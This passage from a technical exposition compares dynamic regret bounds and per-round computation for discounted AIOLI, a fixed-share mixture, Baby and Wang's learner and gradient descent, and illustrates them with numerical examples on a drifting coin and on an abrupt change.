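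The best β depends on P, which the learner does not know. Xie and colleagues therefore run several copies with different discount factors and average their probabilities, weighted by past performance. In the running setting, this takes 24 copies and adds at most ln 24 ≈ 3.2 nats. Each round takes on the order of d² operations, up to logarithmic factors.

The table compares this bound with gradient descent and with two other bounds that Xie and colleagues list. The values assume d = 10, B = 20 and a million rounds. They leave out constants, as well as logarithmic factors where the stated order omits them. A path length of 40 corresponds to one complete reversal of the longest allowed weight vector.

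| Learner | Dynamic regret, order | P = 1 | P = 40 | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby and Wang's 2021 learner | d^3.5 · exp(B) · n^(1/3) P^(2/3) | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | d³ |
| Mixture with fixed share | d n^(1/3) P^(2/3) | 1,000 | 12,000 | d¹²n¹¹ + n²³ |
| Discounted AIOLI | dB ln(Bn) + √(dBnP) | 17,500 | 93,000 | d² |
| Gradient descent | √(n(B² + BP)) | 20,500 | 35,000 | d |

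*Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) introduces the mixture. After each round it moves 1/n of the probability back to the prior, so no weight vector becomes too unlikely to recover. Its bound is the smallest in the table, but the order omits a dependence on B. Its prior has standard deviation 1, so a comparator of length 20 starts with a penalty of about 200 nats. The mixture is impractical because it needs about 10¹³⁸ computation steps per round.

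Gradient descent is a stronger competitor than the comparison by Xie and colleagues suggests, since they leave it out. The earlier proof for a fixed comparator followed the squared distance between the learner's weight vector and the comparator. If the comparator moves by Δ, this squared distance grows by at most 4BΔ, so with a suitable step size the dynamic regret is at most √(n(B² + 4BP)). The 2018 paper on dynamic environments obtains a bound of the same order without knowing the path length P, by combining copies of gradient descent with different step sizes. The path-length term has no factor d. With the explicit constants of both proofs, discounted AIOLI has the smaller bound in the running setting only if P is below about 0.16, which is very slow drift. For a fixed comparator, its bound is about 3,100 nats, against 20,000 for gradient descent. Averaging the two learners' probabilities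 adds at most ln 2 to the loss of the better one, so running both guarantees the smaller bound plus 0.7 nats.

On the changing coin, the explicit bound for discounted AIOLI with P = 4.39 is 382 nats, slightly more than the add-one rule's actual 371. Xie and colleagues also state their result with a finer measure than path length. It counts how much each move of the comparator raises the loss on past examples, weighting recent ones more. Moving from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the loss by 2.20 on past heads and lowers it on past tails. Decreases count as zero, so the measure is about 1.98 and the bound falls to about 265 nats. Actual regret can be much lower than either bound. By a rough calculation, dynamic regret is about 40 nats for a rule that estimates the coin's bias with the corresponding discount factor, 0.976, which halves the weight of a toss every 28 rounds.

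For an abrupt change, path length overstates the difficulty in the running setting as well. Suppose the best weight vector reverses once, at an unknown time. A mixture over all million possible change times, with an ordinary mixture predictor before and after each, has dynamic regret of at most 2 × 74 + ln 1,000,000 ≈ 162 nats, while the bound for gradient descent is 60,000. But this learner must run about a million mixture predictors side by side, and even one takes too much computation to run with proven accuracy.
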